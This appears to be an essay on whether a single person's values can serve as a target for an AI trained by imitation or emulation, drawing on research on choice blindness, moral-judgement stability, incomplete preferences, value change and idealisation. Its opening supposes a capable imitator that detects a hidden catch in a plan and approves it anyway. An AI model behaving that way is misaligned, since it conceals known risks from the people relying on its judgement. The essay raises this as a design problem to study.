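Better imitation would still leave a problem when Mara judges something at the limit of her understanding. Suppose another system proposes a plan for supplying a city with food, and the plan has a hidden catch that she wouldn't notice. An accurate imitator approves the plan because she would, but the designers wanted the verdict she would give if she understood it. The two verdicts are the same on simple plans, so the system can't learn from her judgements of those plans which verdict to predict. When the training data includes her mistakes, imitation rewards the system for reproducing them. A capable imitator may detect the catch and still approve the plan as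 Mara would.

Designers could test for this on a small scale by training a model on a child's judgements and checking whether it gives any weight to an adult's answers where the two differ. They could also keep several models that fit Mara's past judgements and reject a plan if any of the models rejects it. This resembles the imitator that queries the person when its models disagree, but here asking Mara wouldn't help, because she can't see the catch either. HCH might find the catch if one copy looked closely at the right clause of the plan, but another copy would first have to suspect that clause enough to ask about it.

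## Does a person have a single set of values to copy?

A person may have no single answer to a question, even at one moment. Every proposal to use Mara as a target assumes that she does, because the system that learns from her needs one goal to pursue or one score to maximise. The designers in the food-plan example, for instance, want the verdict she would give if she understood the plan, and they assume that exactly one such verdict exists.

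To state the objection exactly, let $q$ be an issue, such as how much chickens matter, and let $w$ be a way of getting Mara's view of it, such as asking a question with a particular wording, having her name a price, or having her choose between two dinners. A perfect simulation gives her response $A(q, w)$ for every $q$ and $w$, but designers need a target $T(q)$ that depends only on the issue. If Mara responds the same way for every reasonable $w$, that response can serve as $T(q)$. If she doesn't, and nothing about her makes one $w$ the right one, designers who pick a $w$ are choosing part of the system's goal themselves.

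If Mara's values are inconsistent, perhaps no single account of what she wants is true. This goes further than the problem of splitting behaviour into planner and reward, where many accounts fit everything she does but one of them could still be true. A better simulation wouldn't help, because it would reproduce her inconsistencies.

The objection has several versions, which need different evidence and replies. Mara's answers might depend on how someone puts the question. She might hold conflicting values and have no fixed rate for trading one against another. Or her mind might consist of parts that want different things.

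### Answers that change with the question

The classic example comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971, in which the bet someone preferred depended on whether she was choosing or pricing. They offered people pairs of bets worth roughly the same on average, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people took the likely small win when choosing between the two, but when the same people put a price on each bet, many gave the unlikely large win the higher price.

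A common explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. The effect has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who set out to discredit it, reproduced it in 1979.

Designers could meet the same problem with Mara. She may think mainly about the chickens when they ask her to choose between chicken and lentils, but mainly about the taste when they ask how much she would pay for each dish. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Lichtenstein and Slovic's later work for the view that people construct their preferences. On this view, someone who hears a question often works out a preference from her reasons and values rather than looking up one she already had, and the question affects which reasons and values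 come to mind.

People expect moral convictions to be firmer than preferences between bets. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions with a magic trick. They asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles and half rated topical issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different wording underneath, which reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments ought to forbid surveillance now saw her own mark beside the statement that they ought to permit it.

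Participants corrected 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those on topical issues, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing their original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

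Weak opinions only partly explain why people missed the reversals. People noticed more often when their original ratings were more extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when those ratings were at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more often than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. They are wary of concluding that an opinion someone can reverse in this way isn't a real opinion, because that would mean about half of Swedes have no real opinions on the most visible moral issues of the day. They are also wary of concluding that the survey simply failed to record people's true opinions, because it would then be strange that people argued so convincingly for the reversed ones.

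A newer study, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), questions whether people are blind at all. In two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the one they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. In the first experiment, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% after the researchers explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which suggests that they noticed but kept quiet. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. With photographs of faces, the total was 72%.

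Some of Hall's participants probably also noticed the reversals without saying so, but perhaps too few to explain most of his result. When his team asked afterwards whether anything had seemed odd, few of those who had kept quiet said yes. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to religious beliefs, such as whether there is life after death. In three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified reversed answers, and their later attitudes moved strongly toward the reversed position. People who were only being polite to an experimenter would have less reason to change their later answers.

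Even if the sceptics are right, the result is a problem for value learning. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they knew they hadn't chosen. If Mara does this in an interview, a simulation built from the transcript will learn reasons she never had.

### How steady are moral judgements?

Choice blindness experiments require deception, but a simpler test is to ask someone the same moral question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that people expect moral judgements to be more consistent than tastes. Nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday owes an explanation. Mara's case is hard partly because her dinner is a matter of both taste and morality.

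Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Six to eight days later, they gave them the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed, so that participants would be less likely to remember their answers. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. In the dilemmas labelled shark, gas and footbridge, about half the participants changed their rating on a seven-point scale. Fewer (16%, 20% and 10% respectively) crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

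These dilemmas are artificial and deliberately hard, but that doesn't seem to explain the wavering. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's judgements about the dilemmas were roughly as stable as their judgements about general moral statements from two standard questionnaires. He also couldn't easily explain the changes in judgement as people changing their minds for reasons.

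Retesting with identical wording doesn't show how much the wording matters. Most studies of wording give two groups different versions of a question. A difference between the groups shows that some people are sensitive to the wording, but not which ones or how many. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) gave the same people different versions, which is what the objection about Mara requires. They tested four kinds of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

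In the largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, a decision that hospitals face. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, the number of children they supported and how much they drank. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

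On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the considerations were more evenly balanced. A smaller earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found over ten sessions that people were less consistent on comparisons they considered difficult.

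Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models of the same person agreed. Some participants seemed to have simplified their thinking and come to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. A system that learns a kidney allocation policy from one session might have learned a different one if the same person had answered on another day.

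### Values without an exchange rate

Mara might have no single answer even if the wording of a question never affected her. Suppose her grandmother is turning ninety and will cook the chicken dish that the family has eaten at every birthday for fifty years. The household system has to tell her grandmother what Mara will eat. Mara cares about animals and about her grandmother, and she can't say that either meal would be better. This isn't a case of weak will, because she endorses both concerns.

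Economists and AI researchers usually represent preferences by a utility function $u$, which gives each option a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so someone with a utility function either prefers one of any two options or values them equally. This property is called completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that real people also have preferential gaps, pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor value the two equally. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

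A gap can look like a tie, but slightly improving one option distinguishes them. Suppose Mara could also bring her grandmother flowers if she eats the lentils. The table gives invented scores for how well each option serves her two concerns.

| Option | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 9 | 3 |
| Lentils and flowers | 9 | 4 |
| Chicken | 2 | 8 |

Mara prefers lentils with flowers to plain lentils. If she valued plain lentils and chicken equally, then

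$$u(\text{lentils and flowers}) > u(\text{lentils}) = u(\text{chicken}),$$

so the flowers would settle the matter in favour of lentils. But she may be just as torn as before, since flowers don't make up for refusing the family dish. In that case no utility function can represent her preferences.

Designers could also represent them by keeping the two scores separate and counting one option as better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Lentils with flowers then beat plain lentils, and neither beats the chicken. Or they could give each option a range of values instead of a single number, and treat overlapping ranges as a gap. This is cruder, because the ranges for lentils with and without flowers would probably overlap too, and the system would no longer rank the lentils with flowers higher.

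A traditional argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose Mara's system has planned on lentils and flowers. It switches to chicken, then from chicken to lentils without flowers. As far as it can tell, neither switch makes things worse, but together they lose her the flowers. The system can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise denies that a rational agent needs a complete ranking to avoid exploitation.

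The paper suggests modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as kindness to animals and loyalty to family. She then tries to commensurate these standards, or weigh them against each other in the situation at hand, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. This would help explain why answers change with the question. Mara's concern for animals and her loyalty could both be stable, while the weight she gives each depends on what the question brings to mind. A simulation could then capture her values accurately, but there would be no fixed weighting between them to copy.

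The usual ways of collecting data hide such gaps. Participants in the kidney study had to name one patient, and people who rate chatbot answers for AI companies generally have to say which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a fully rational person to choose between options she can't compare makes her look less than fully rational. If Mara has to choose, she may pick lentils today and chicken tomorrow, and a system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the difference as error.

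*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that preference data can't reveal someone's values where she has no preference. It also argues that the same problem affects the alternative target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which is the norms that suit an AI system's social role. A good household assistant should respect Mara's principles and protect her relationships. On her grandmother's birthday those norms conflict, as her own values do, and as with her values, there is no set rate for trading one off against the other.

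### Which part of Mara should the simulation speak for?

Some accounts of the mind go further and deny that one agent holds all these values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the mildest version in 1971, when he distinguished first-order desires for things in the world, such as a drug, from second-order desires about one's own desires. Sotala uses Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants not to want the drug to argue that a single utility function represents inner conflict badly.

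Frankfurt placed special importance on which desire a person wants to act on. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to stop. A willing addict is just as dependent and is glad of it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. Mara could be like any of these three. If she wants to choose her dinners out of concern for animals, the system has a reason to favour that concern, even though she usually acts on her appetite.

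But it isn't obvious that second-order desires should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so its higher level gives it no special authority. Always siding with second-order desires can also give terrible answers. A gay man who grew up believing that his attractions were sinful may sincerely want to be rid of them, and a system that followed this rule would help him suppress something he might later regard as central to who he is.

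Other theories divide the person more thoroughly. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie compares a person to a group of interests that bargain with each other, because the appeal of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. He describes its present value as roughly

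$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose eating chicken is worth 5 to Mara at dinner, while the satisfaction of having kept her resolution is worth 8 and arrives an hour later. Let $k$ be 1 per hour. At breakfast, ten hours before dinner, the chicken is worth $5/11 \approx 0.45$ and the satisfaction $8/12 \approx 0.67$, so she plans to eat lentils. At the table the figures are $5$ and $8/2 = 4$, so she orders the chicken.

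The idea that a person is made up of parts may be only a metaphor, but Sotala's evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately gives it some support. It doesn't follow that either process is an agent with its own values.

If Mara does consist of parts, an emulation of her contains all of them, and which part designers learn about depends on how they consult it. They would learn about her resolutions from what it types at breakfast and about her appetite from what it orders at dinner. A behavioural simulation made from interviews mostly represents the part of her that talks to interviewers.

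Designers could instead treat the parts as people in a negotiation and look for a compromise. They would then have to decide how much each part counts and how many parts there are, and nothing in Mara's brain obviously fixes the correct number. If they treat her tastes for salt, fat and crisp skin as three parts and her concern for animals as one, a simple vote favours eating the chicken.

### Is the inconsistency only noise?

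Defenders of a single target can reply that inconsistent answers don't show that a person has no values, just as a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram doesn't show that its owner has no weight. In Keswani's study, people gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time, even to the hardest pairs. Participants in Park and colleagues' study similarly repeated about 80% of their survey answers.

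Repetition removes this kind of noise quickly. Suppose Mara gives her real view on 80% of occasions and slips on the rest. If designers ask a perfect simulation of her the same question on nine independent occasions, the majority answer will match her real view about 98% of the time. This is a good answer to much of the evidence on stability, because ticking the wrong box once when she was tired doesn't erase Mara's concern for animals.

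Averaging repeated answers works less well for preference reversals and framing, because those errors shift the answers in the same direction each time. If asking for a price makes Mara think about taste, asking a thousand times will give a very precise answer about taste. Designers could average over many wordings, but they would have to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them.

Defenders can also argue that gaps in people's preferences are near-ties blurred by noise. A perfect simulation would let us test this with the common error model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its value. Suppose the simulated Mara picks lentils with flowers over plain lentils nine times in ten, and splits evenly between plain lentils and chicken. Under the model, she must also pick lentils with flowers over chicken nine times in ten, because the flowers add the same value in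 both comparisons. If she splits evenly between those two instead, the model is wrong.

That result wouldn't quite prove that she has a gap, since choices between very different meals might be noisier than choices between similar ones. The kidney studies don't settle this either, because both accounts predict that people will waver most on the hardest pairs.

In Mara's case, this reply means repeating the question and acting on the most common answer. That would probably settle how she votes, but averaging wouldn't remove the conflict between her orders and her promises, because that conflict isn't noise.

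### A whole distribution as the target

Perhaps we should not expect one answer. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes judging a copy of a person by whether it reproduces the range of things that person might do. He divides what an observer recognises as a person's identity into six parts, and the table lists them for Mara.

| Part | What it covers | For Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Generative substrate | The machinery that produces speech and action | Her brain, voice and body |
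| Dispositions | Values, traits and style | Concern for animals, a liking for chicken |
| Memory | Biography, culture and knowledge | Fifty years of family birthdays |
| Update dynamics | How experience changes her | What an argument or a quarrel does to her views |
| Context | The present situation | Who is at the table, how someone words a question |
| Exogenous contingencies | Outside events with lasting consequences for her | Her grandmother's death |

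Brunet acknowledges that the parts overlap. For example, how someone learns could count as a disposition or as part of how she changes. He also says one can't literally add them up, because an event changes a person only through how she responds to it.

Like Mineault and colleagues, he compares modelling a person to predicting the climate instead of the weather. A copy that starts out identical to Mara will soon behave differently from her because different things happen to it, and that isn't a fault. Brunet thinks that over long periods a copy should have climate fidelity, which means matching

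$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{history}, \text{context}).$$

Mara and her neighbour might both order chicken four nights in five, but Mara orders lentils when her vegetarian friend is there and the neighbour orders them when money is short. A copy that matched only the overall frequency could be a copy of either woman, so the conditions behind each choice matter too. Brunet would test copies by repeating similar situations and comparing the spread of their responses with the person's own. A copy would be expected to vary as the person does, not to be perfectly consistent. He presents this as a framework and a programme of experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

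This describes a person better than a list of fixed answers does, and it suits imitation well. A system that imitates Mara orders chicken on about four evenings in five and chooses the evenings roughly as she would. That is sensible for ordinary dinners, where no single order matters much.

A distribution of responses is less helpful when a system has to make one important decision. Suppose Mara would rate a proposal 2 out of 9 half the time and 8 the other half. The average, 5, is a lukewarm view that she never holds. Picking one of her possible responses at random gives a view she does hold, but it leaves a serious matter to chance. Taking the most common response doesn't work when two are equally common. The distribution does at least show that Mara is divided, which a single answer would hide, and a cautious system could respond by avoiding anything irreversible.

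Climate fidelity also doesn't determine which question designers should ask. The wording of a question is part of its context, so a perfect copy of Mara gives one distribution of answers when designers ask it for a price and another when they ask it to choose. The copy reproduces $A(q, w)$ in full, including its randomness, but the designers still have to work out $T(q)$ from it.

### Letting her settle it

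People with conflicting values usually reach a decision by thinking and talking to friends, so perhaps the simulated Mara can do the same. She doesn't need an answer in advance if she reaches one the way the original would, and that answer is then hers in the same sense as any other decision she makes.

This is the most promising reply because it lets Mara weigh her own values. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people sometimes revised a moral judgement after hearing a strong argument against it, or after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. The simulated Mara could compare her votes with her dinner orders and decide which to change. She could also decide what to do about her grandmother's birthday, perhaps eating the family dish once a year and lentils otherwise.

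Reasoning can also entrench a view reached by accident. Hall's participants argued sincerely for positions that had been attributed to them using a slip of paper, and McKay's participants carried some of the change into their later attitudes. If the simulated Mara starts from a slightly wrong summary of her past opinions, she may build a good case for that summary. If her mind does consist of parts, deliberation will tend to favour whichever part is best at arguing over parts such as an appetite for chicken.

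Her situation could affect the outcome too. Brunet conjectures that a copy which knows its operators can reset it will, over time, show less caution and commitment than someone who has to live with the consequences. The conjecture is untested and depends on several assumptions, including that a copy can't easily fake caution and commitment. It might apply here, because the simulated Mara knows she won't have to watch her grandmother's face when she refuses the dish, and so may find it easier to stand on principle.

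If the conflict is a real gap, Mara's reasons don't determine which meal she should choose. She may then settle the matter by committing herself to one, much as someone with equally good reasons to become a doctor or a musician eventually just chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts such acts of will among the things that can give people reasons. Two runs of a perfect simulation could end in opposite commitments, either of which Mara herself might have made. Designers who run it once will get a clear instruction and may not realise that a second run could have reversed it.

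According to this reply, the system should let the simulated Mara think over an ordinary dinner and follow her decision. For the birthday, the system would do better to ask the living Mara, since she will have to keep the commitment. If it asks the simulation and the simulated Mara gives up chicken for good, it will be acting on a promise that the living Mara never made.

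## Which version of the person should count?

Simply getting older can make the living Mara differ from her simulation, because a brain scan or an interview transcript records her at one point in time. Suppose researchers record her at forty, when she votes for animal-welfare laws and eats chicken but intends to stop. By fifty she has moved to the country and keeps hens. She kills the old ones and eats them without regret, and she thinks the people who wrote those laws had no experience with chickens. Her household system still works from the recording. Should it follow the wishes she had at forty or the ones she has at fifty?

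The system could follow Mara's values as recorded at forty. The designers have evidence about those values, and a system that serves them gains nothing by changing what she wants later. It could instead follow her current values, since people normally get to change their minds. Or it could follow her idealised values, meaning what she would want under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts.

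In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case where the earlier self has a strong claim. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. In middle age he begs her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged one can't release her from it.

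The household system is in a similar position to the nobleman's wife, but the nobleman asked for his younger self to bind his older self, while Mara only agreed to a recording. Without an instruction like his, the present Mara seems to have the better claim because she has to live with the system, at least when the decision is about her own dinner.

### How much do values change?

The choice between the recorded Mara and the later one matters only if values change a good deal. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that they change more than people expect. The researchers used the website of a French television programme to ask 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected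 to in ten years' time.

The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the recollections of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. Thirty-year-olds predicted they would change less by forty than forty-year-olds remembered changing since thirty. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

The study did not follow people for ten years to compare their predictions with how much they changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the older participants might have misremembered how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection for personality, using a separate survey that tested the same people about ten years apart. The change in that survey was close to what participants in their study recalled and larger than what participants predicted, although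 the survey used a different questionnaire. Quoidbach and colleagues did not make a similar check for values.

Jarrett also repeated a statistical objection. Suppose Mara rates her concern for animals at 6 out of 9 and thinks it equally likely to be 4 or 8 in ten years. Her best single guess is 6, so she predicts no change, although she is sure to move by two points. If $v_0$ is her present rating and $V$ her future one, then

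$$|\mathbb{E}[V] - v_0| \le \mathbb{E}|V - v_0|.$$

Sensible forecasts will therefore show less change than memories do, even if nobody has an illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues had asked another group how much they had changed or would change "as a person". That wording avoids the problem of direction, and the gap remained, but the question wasn't about values either.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, supplied the missing follow-up by tracking 155 US college students for a year and another 203 for four months around graduation. The students rated ten values and predicted their later ratings, then rated the values again and tried to recall their first answers. They did the same for personality, and the second group also took a factual quiz. Across these measures, people changed more than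 they had predicted and more than they remembered. They were particularly bad at predicting declines, such as a value coming to matter less to them.

Some of this change is probably noise, because ratings from one sitting agree more closely than ratings a year apart, even when someone's values haven't changed. Noise is less likely to explain the students' optimism, since random errors should lower ratings about as often as they raise them.

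Whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change can depend on how the errors are counted. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that questioned American adults three times, about nine years apart. In their reply to Quoidbach's team, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020), they report that 36% of people expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Most people therefore didn't underestimate the change, but the average prediction was still too low, at 0.82 points on an eleven-point scale compared with an actual change of 0.97.

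Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly anything else they were asked about. But in data on about 167,000 people from four countries, average personality changed as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more.

None of these studies followed adults for a decade and compared their values with what they had predicted, so nobody knows how large the error is for values. But if Mara says at forty that the recording will still represent her at fifty, her confidence is weak evidence that it will.

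### Experiences that change the judge

Mara at forty may not be able to imagine life in the country well enough to decide whether the woman she would become there deserves a say. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make such a judgment impossible, because a person can learn what they are like only by having them, and they can also change what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and it may alter how much she values sleep, work and the child itself. If she decides by her present preferences, she ignores those of the person who will live with the result. But she doesn't yet know her future preferences, and it isn't clear why she should defer to them.

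A perfect simulation would help with the first difficulty. Designers could put a copy of Mara through ten years of simulated country life and ask her how she likes it. They still wouldn't know whether to believe the copy or the Mara who hasn't gone. The table gives invented ratings out of ten.

| | Stay in the city | Move to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Mara before moving | 7 | 4 |
| Mara after moving | 3 | 8 |

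Each Mara prefers the life she has. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone in this position should combine the values of her different selves, giving each a weight. If the two Maras count equally, moving wins by 6 to 5. If the earlier Mara gets 70% of the weight, staying wins by 5.8 to 5.2. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the method works only if a 7 means the same to both Maras.

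The later Mara's fondness for her hens is a result of moving, so it can't count in full as evidence that she was right to move. This weakens the case for giving her more weight because she has tried both lives. Elizabeth Harman, another philosopher, warns against reasoning from the fact that one will be glad afterwards. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may come to love him and be sincerely glad she had him, but it doesn't follow that having a child at fourteen was a good decision.

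Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Mara could move to the country for that reason, but it would be a strange reason for a household system to move her there.

### What would Mara want if she knew everything?

The dispute between the two Maras might have an answer if one of them is missing information. Mara at fifty may have learned that hens mind less than she thought, or she may just have got used to killing them, and a fully informed Mara would know which.

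Philosophers have long defined what is good for a person by what she would want if she were better informed. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the view that someone's good is what she would want if she could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of everything she might do. Richard Brandt (1979) proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and he counted the desires that survive as rational.

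Peter Railton's version, from his paper *Moral Realism* (1986), uses the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. In Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids.

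The question is what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, not for himself. Lonnie may have a great deal to learn, for instance, even though Lonnie-Plus has no need to learn anything. Designers would likewise ask an informed Mara what she wants for the ordinary Mara.

Vivid knowledge can distort desires as well as correct them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that a person who vividly imagined what happens inside other people's digestive systems might become unable to eat in company, without having learned that doing so is bad. A vivid film of a slaughterhouse may put Mara off chicken because it makes her notice animal suffering she had ignored, or because blood disgusts her. Brandt's test gives the same result in both cases.

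A deeper objection is that perhaps nobody could be fully informed. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare two lives properly, a person needs to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions won't give her that knowledge, so she would have to live the lives. If she lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be not knowing any other way of living, and nobody who remembers a career in Manhattan can experience that. Sobel considers giving her amnesia before each life and restoring all her memories at the end. But she would then have to hold every life in mind at once, including the conflicting verdicts she reached while living them, and it's unclear why her reaction to all these memories should settle how the lives compare.

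Connie Rosati (1995) raised the related problem that how a life looks to someone depends on their character. A cautious person and a reckless one may know the same facts about a year at sea and still see it differently. To appreciate every life she might lead, Mara would need traits that no single person can combine. If the information changed her enough to appreciate them all, the resulting person might be so unlike Mara that Mara would have no reason to listen to her.

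Emulation would make part of Sobel's thought experiment possible. Designers could start a thousand copies of Mara from the same saved state and give each a different life, with no memory of the other lives. This would produce a thousand informed opinions, but Sobel and Rosati doubt that anyone can make sense of merging them into one woman's opinion, and a faster computer wouldn't solve that problem.

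Defenders of full-information accounts can reply that nobody needs to know every possible life. Lonnie-Plus only has to know about milk and dehydration. To choose tonight's dinner, Mara may need only some facts about farms, her health and how she will feel tomorrow. This is a good reply for small decisions, but it is weaker for decisions that shape a life, where the options differ in the ways that Sobel and Rosati describe.

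They can also point out that people make such comparisons anyway. Someone who has been both childless and a parent, or both rich and poor, remembers enough to give useful advice, even though her memories of one life are coloured by the other. More information usually improves judgement, and can do so even if complete information is impossible. This supports asking a better-informed Mara for advice, but it doesn't give designers the exact standpoint they would need to define an AI's goal as whatever the ideal Mara wants.

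### When reasonable procedures disagree

Even if a coherent, well-informed version of Mara is possible, there may be many such versions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, makes this point in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He is a sympathetic critic of the view that a person should value what an idealised version of them would value. That view had been something like his own best guess about ethics.

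Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal in one place. They could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same. A person's values are mixed up with their habits, beliefs and ways of thinking, so idealisation has to turn this mixture into definite values, and nothing outside the procedure shows whether it has gone well. We can check a judge of the time against the actual time, but we have no similar check on a judge of what Mara should value if the judge's verdict is what makes the answer correct.

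One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Reading it looks like brainwashing to him now, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. A fully informed version of him would have read the novel, but the dispute is over whether he should read it.

The order of experiences could also matter. One idealised Mara spends her first year with philosophers and then visits farms, and another visits the farms first. Each eventually learns everything the other does, but the first sees the farms as confirming an argument, while the second sees the argument as a theory by people who have never kept animals. They might still disagree when neither has anything left to learn.

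Carlsmith looks for a way to choose between procedures. The facts about the world don't seem to settle the choice, because they don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Designers could ask Mara how she would like to be idealised, but she has probably never thought about it, she may be as divided on that question as she is on chicken, and she could choose badly. They could ask an idealised Mara instead, but they would already need a procedure for idealising her. Her approval of a procedure after undergoing it wouldn't justify the procedure either, because successful brainwashing would also leave her approving of it.

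Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of Mara reflect for a thousand years, one can still ask whether a hundred copies would have caught a mistake. This problem differs from inconsistency in Mara's present answers, because even if she answered every question consistently today, different ways of idealising her might lead to different values.

Reflection might still lead all these versions to agree. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, but nobody has evidence that it would happen. A less ambitious reply is that partial agreement is enough for many purposes. Hardly any plausible idealised version of Carlsmith would devote his resources to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. Likewise, every reasonable version of Mara might condemn cruelty to hens for its own sake, even if they disagree about eating an old hen. Designers could have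 the system act where the versions agree and ask the living Mara about the rest.

A reader of the essay defended idealisation as a rule of thumb but agreed that it fails as a definition. On this view, we should start with improvements that hardly anyone disputes, such as removing danger and exhaustion, and let the person, now slightly better placed, choose the next one. That seems sensible for the first few steps, but once the obvious problems are gone, the remaining steps raise the same hard questions.

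Carlsmith ends by treating his idealised selves as advisers. He can listen to them, trust them less as they grow stranger, and reject them if he dislikes what they have become. A living person can do this, but an AI can't if its designers have defined its goal as the output of one idealisation, as Christiano's scheme does, because it then has no grounds for rejecting that output.

### Why a running copy drifts

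Mara's copy can become a different person just by being left running, even if designers don't idealise her. At 1,000 times normal speed, a one-minute pause in conversation lasts almost 17 hours for the copy. At 10,000 times, it lives through 27 years in a day. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth's essay on learning to emulate a person, said that his own values had changed over the previous ten years, so a fast copy of him would soon diverge from him.

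The copy would also live in different conditions. Mara's friends tease her about her dinners and argue with her, and she adjusts to them. A copy that thinks much faster than its friends loses most of this company, and other copies of Mara are a poor substitute because they share its blind spots. It can't starve or catch a cold, but it can be paused by someone else. After a few subjective decades, it might care little about ageing parents, money or her knees, which shape much of what the living Mara wants.

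Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raises a more general worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). He suggests that people's moral judgement, like a machine-learning system, may stop working properly outside the conditions in which it developed. New technology could give people powers nobody has held before, or expose them to arguments nobody has met. People might find some of those arguments persuasive because of a weakness in human thinking. A copy with centuries to read and plenty of computing power is more likely than Mara to come across such an argument, and nobody would have practice in resisting it.

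Wyeth replied to the commenter that people usually endorse the ways their values change, so drift isn't necessarily bad. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by their new values. He could imagine several hundred years of drift turning him into someone he would now find horrifying.

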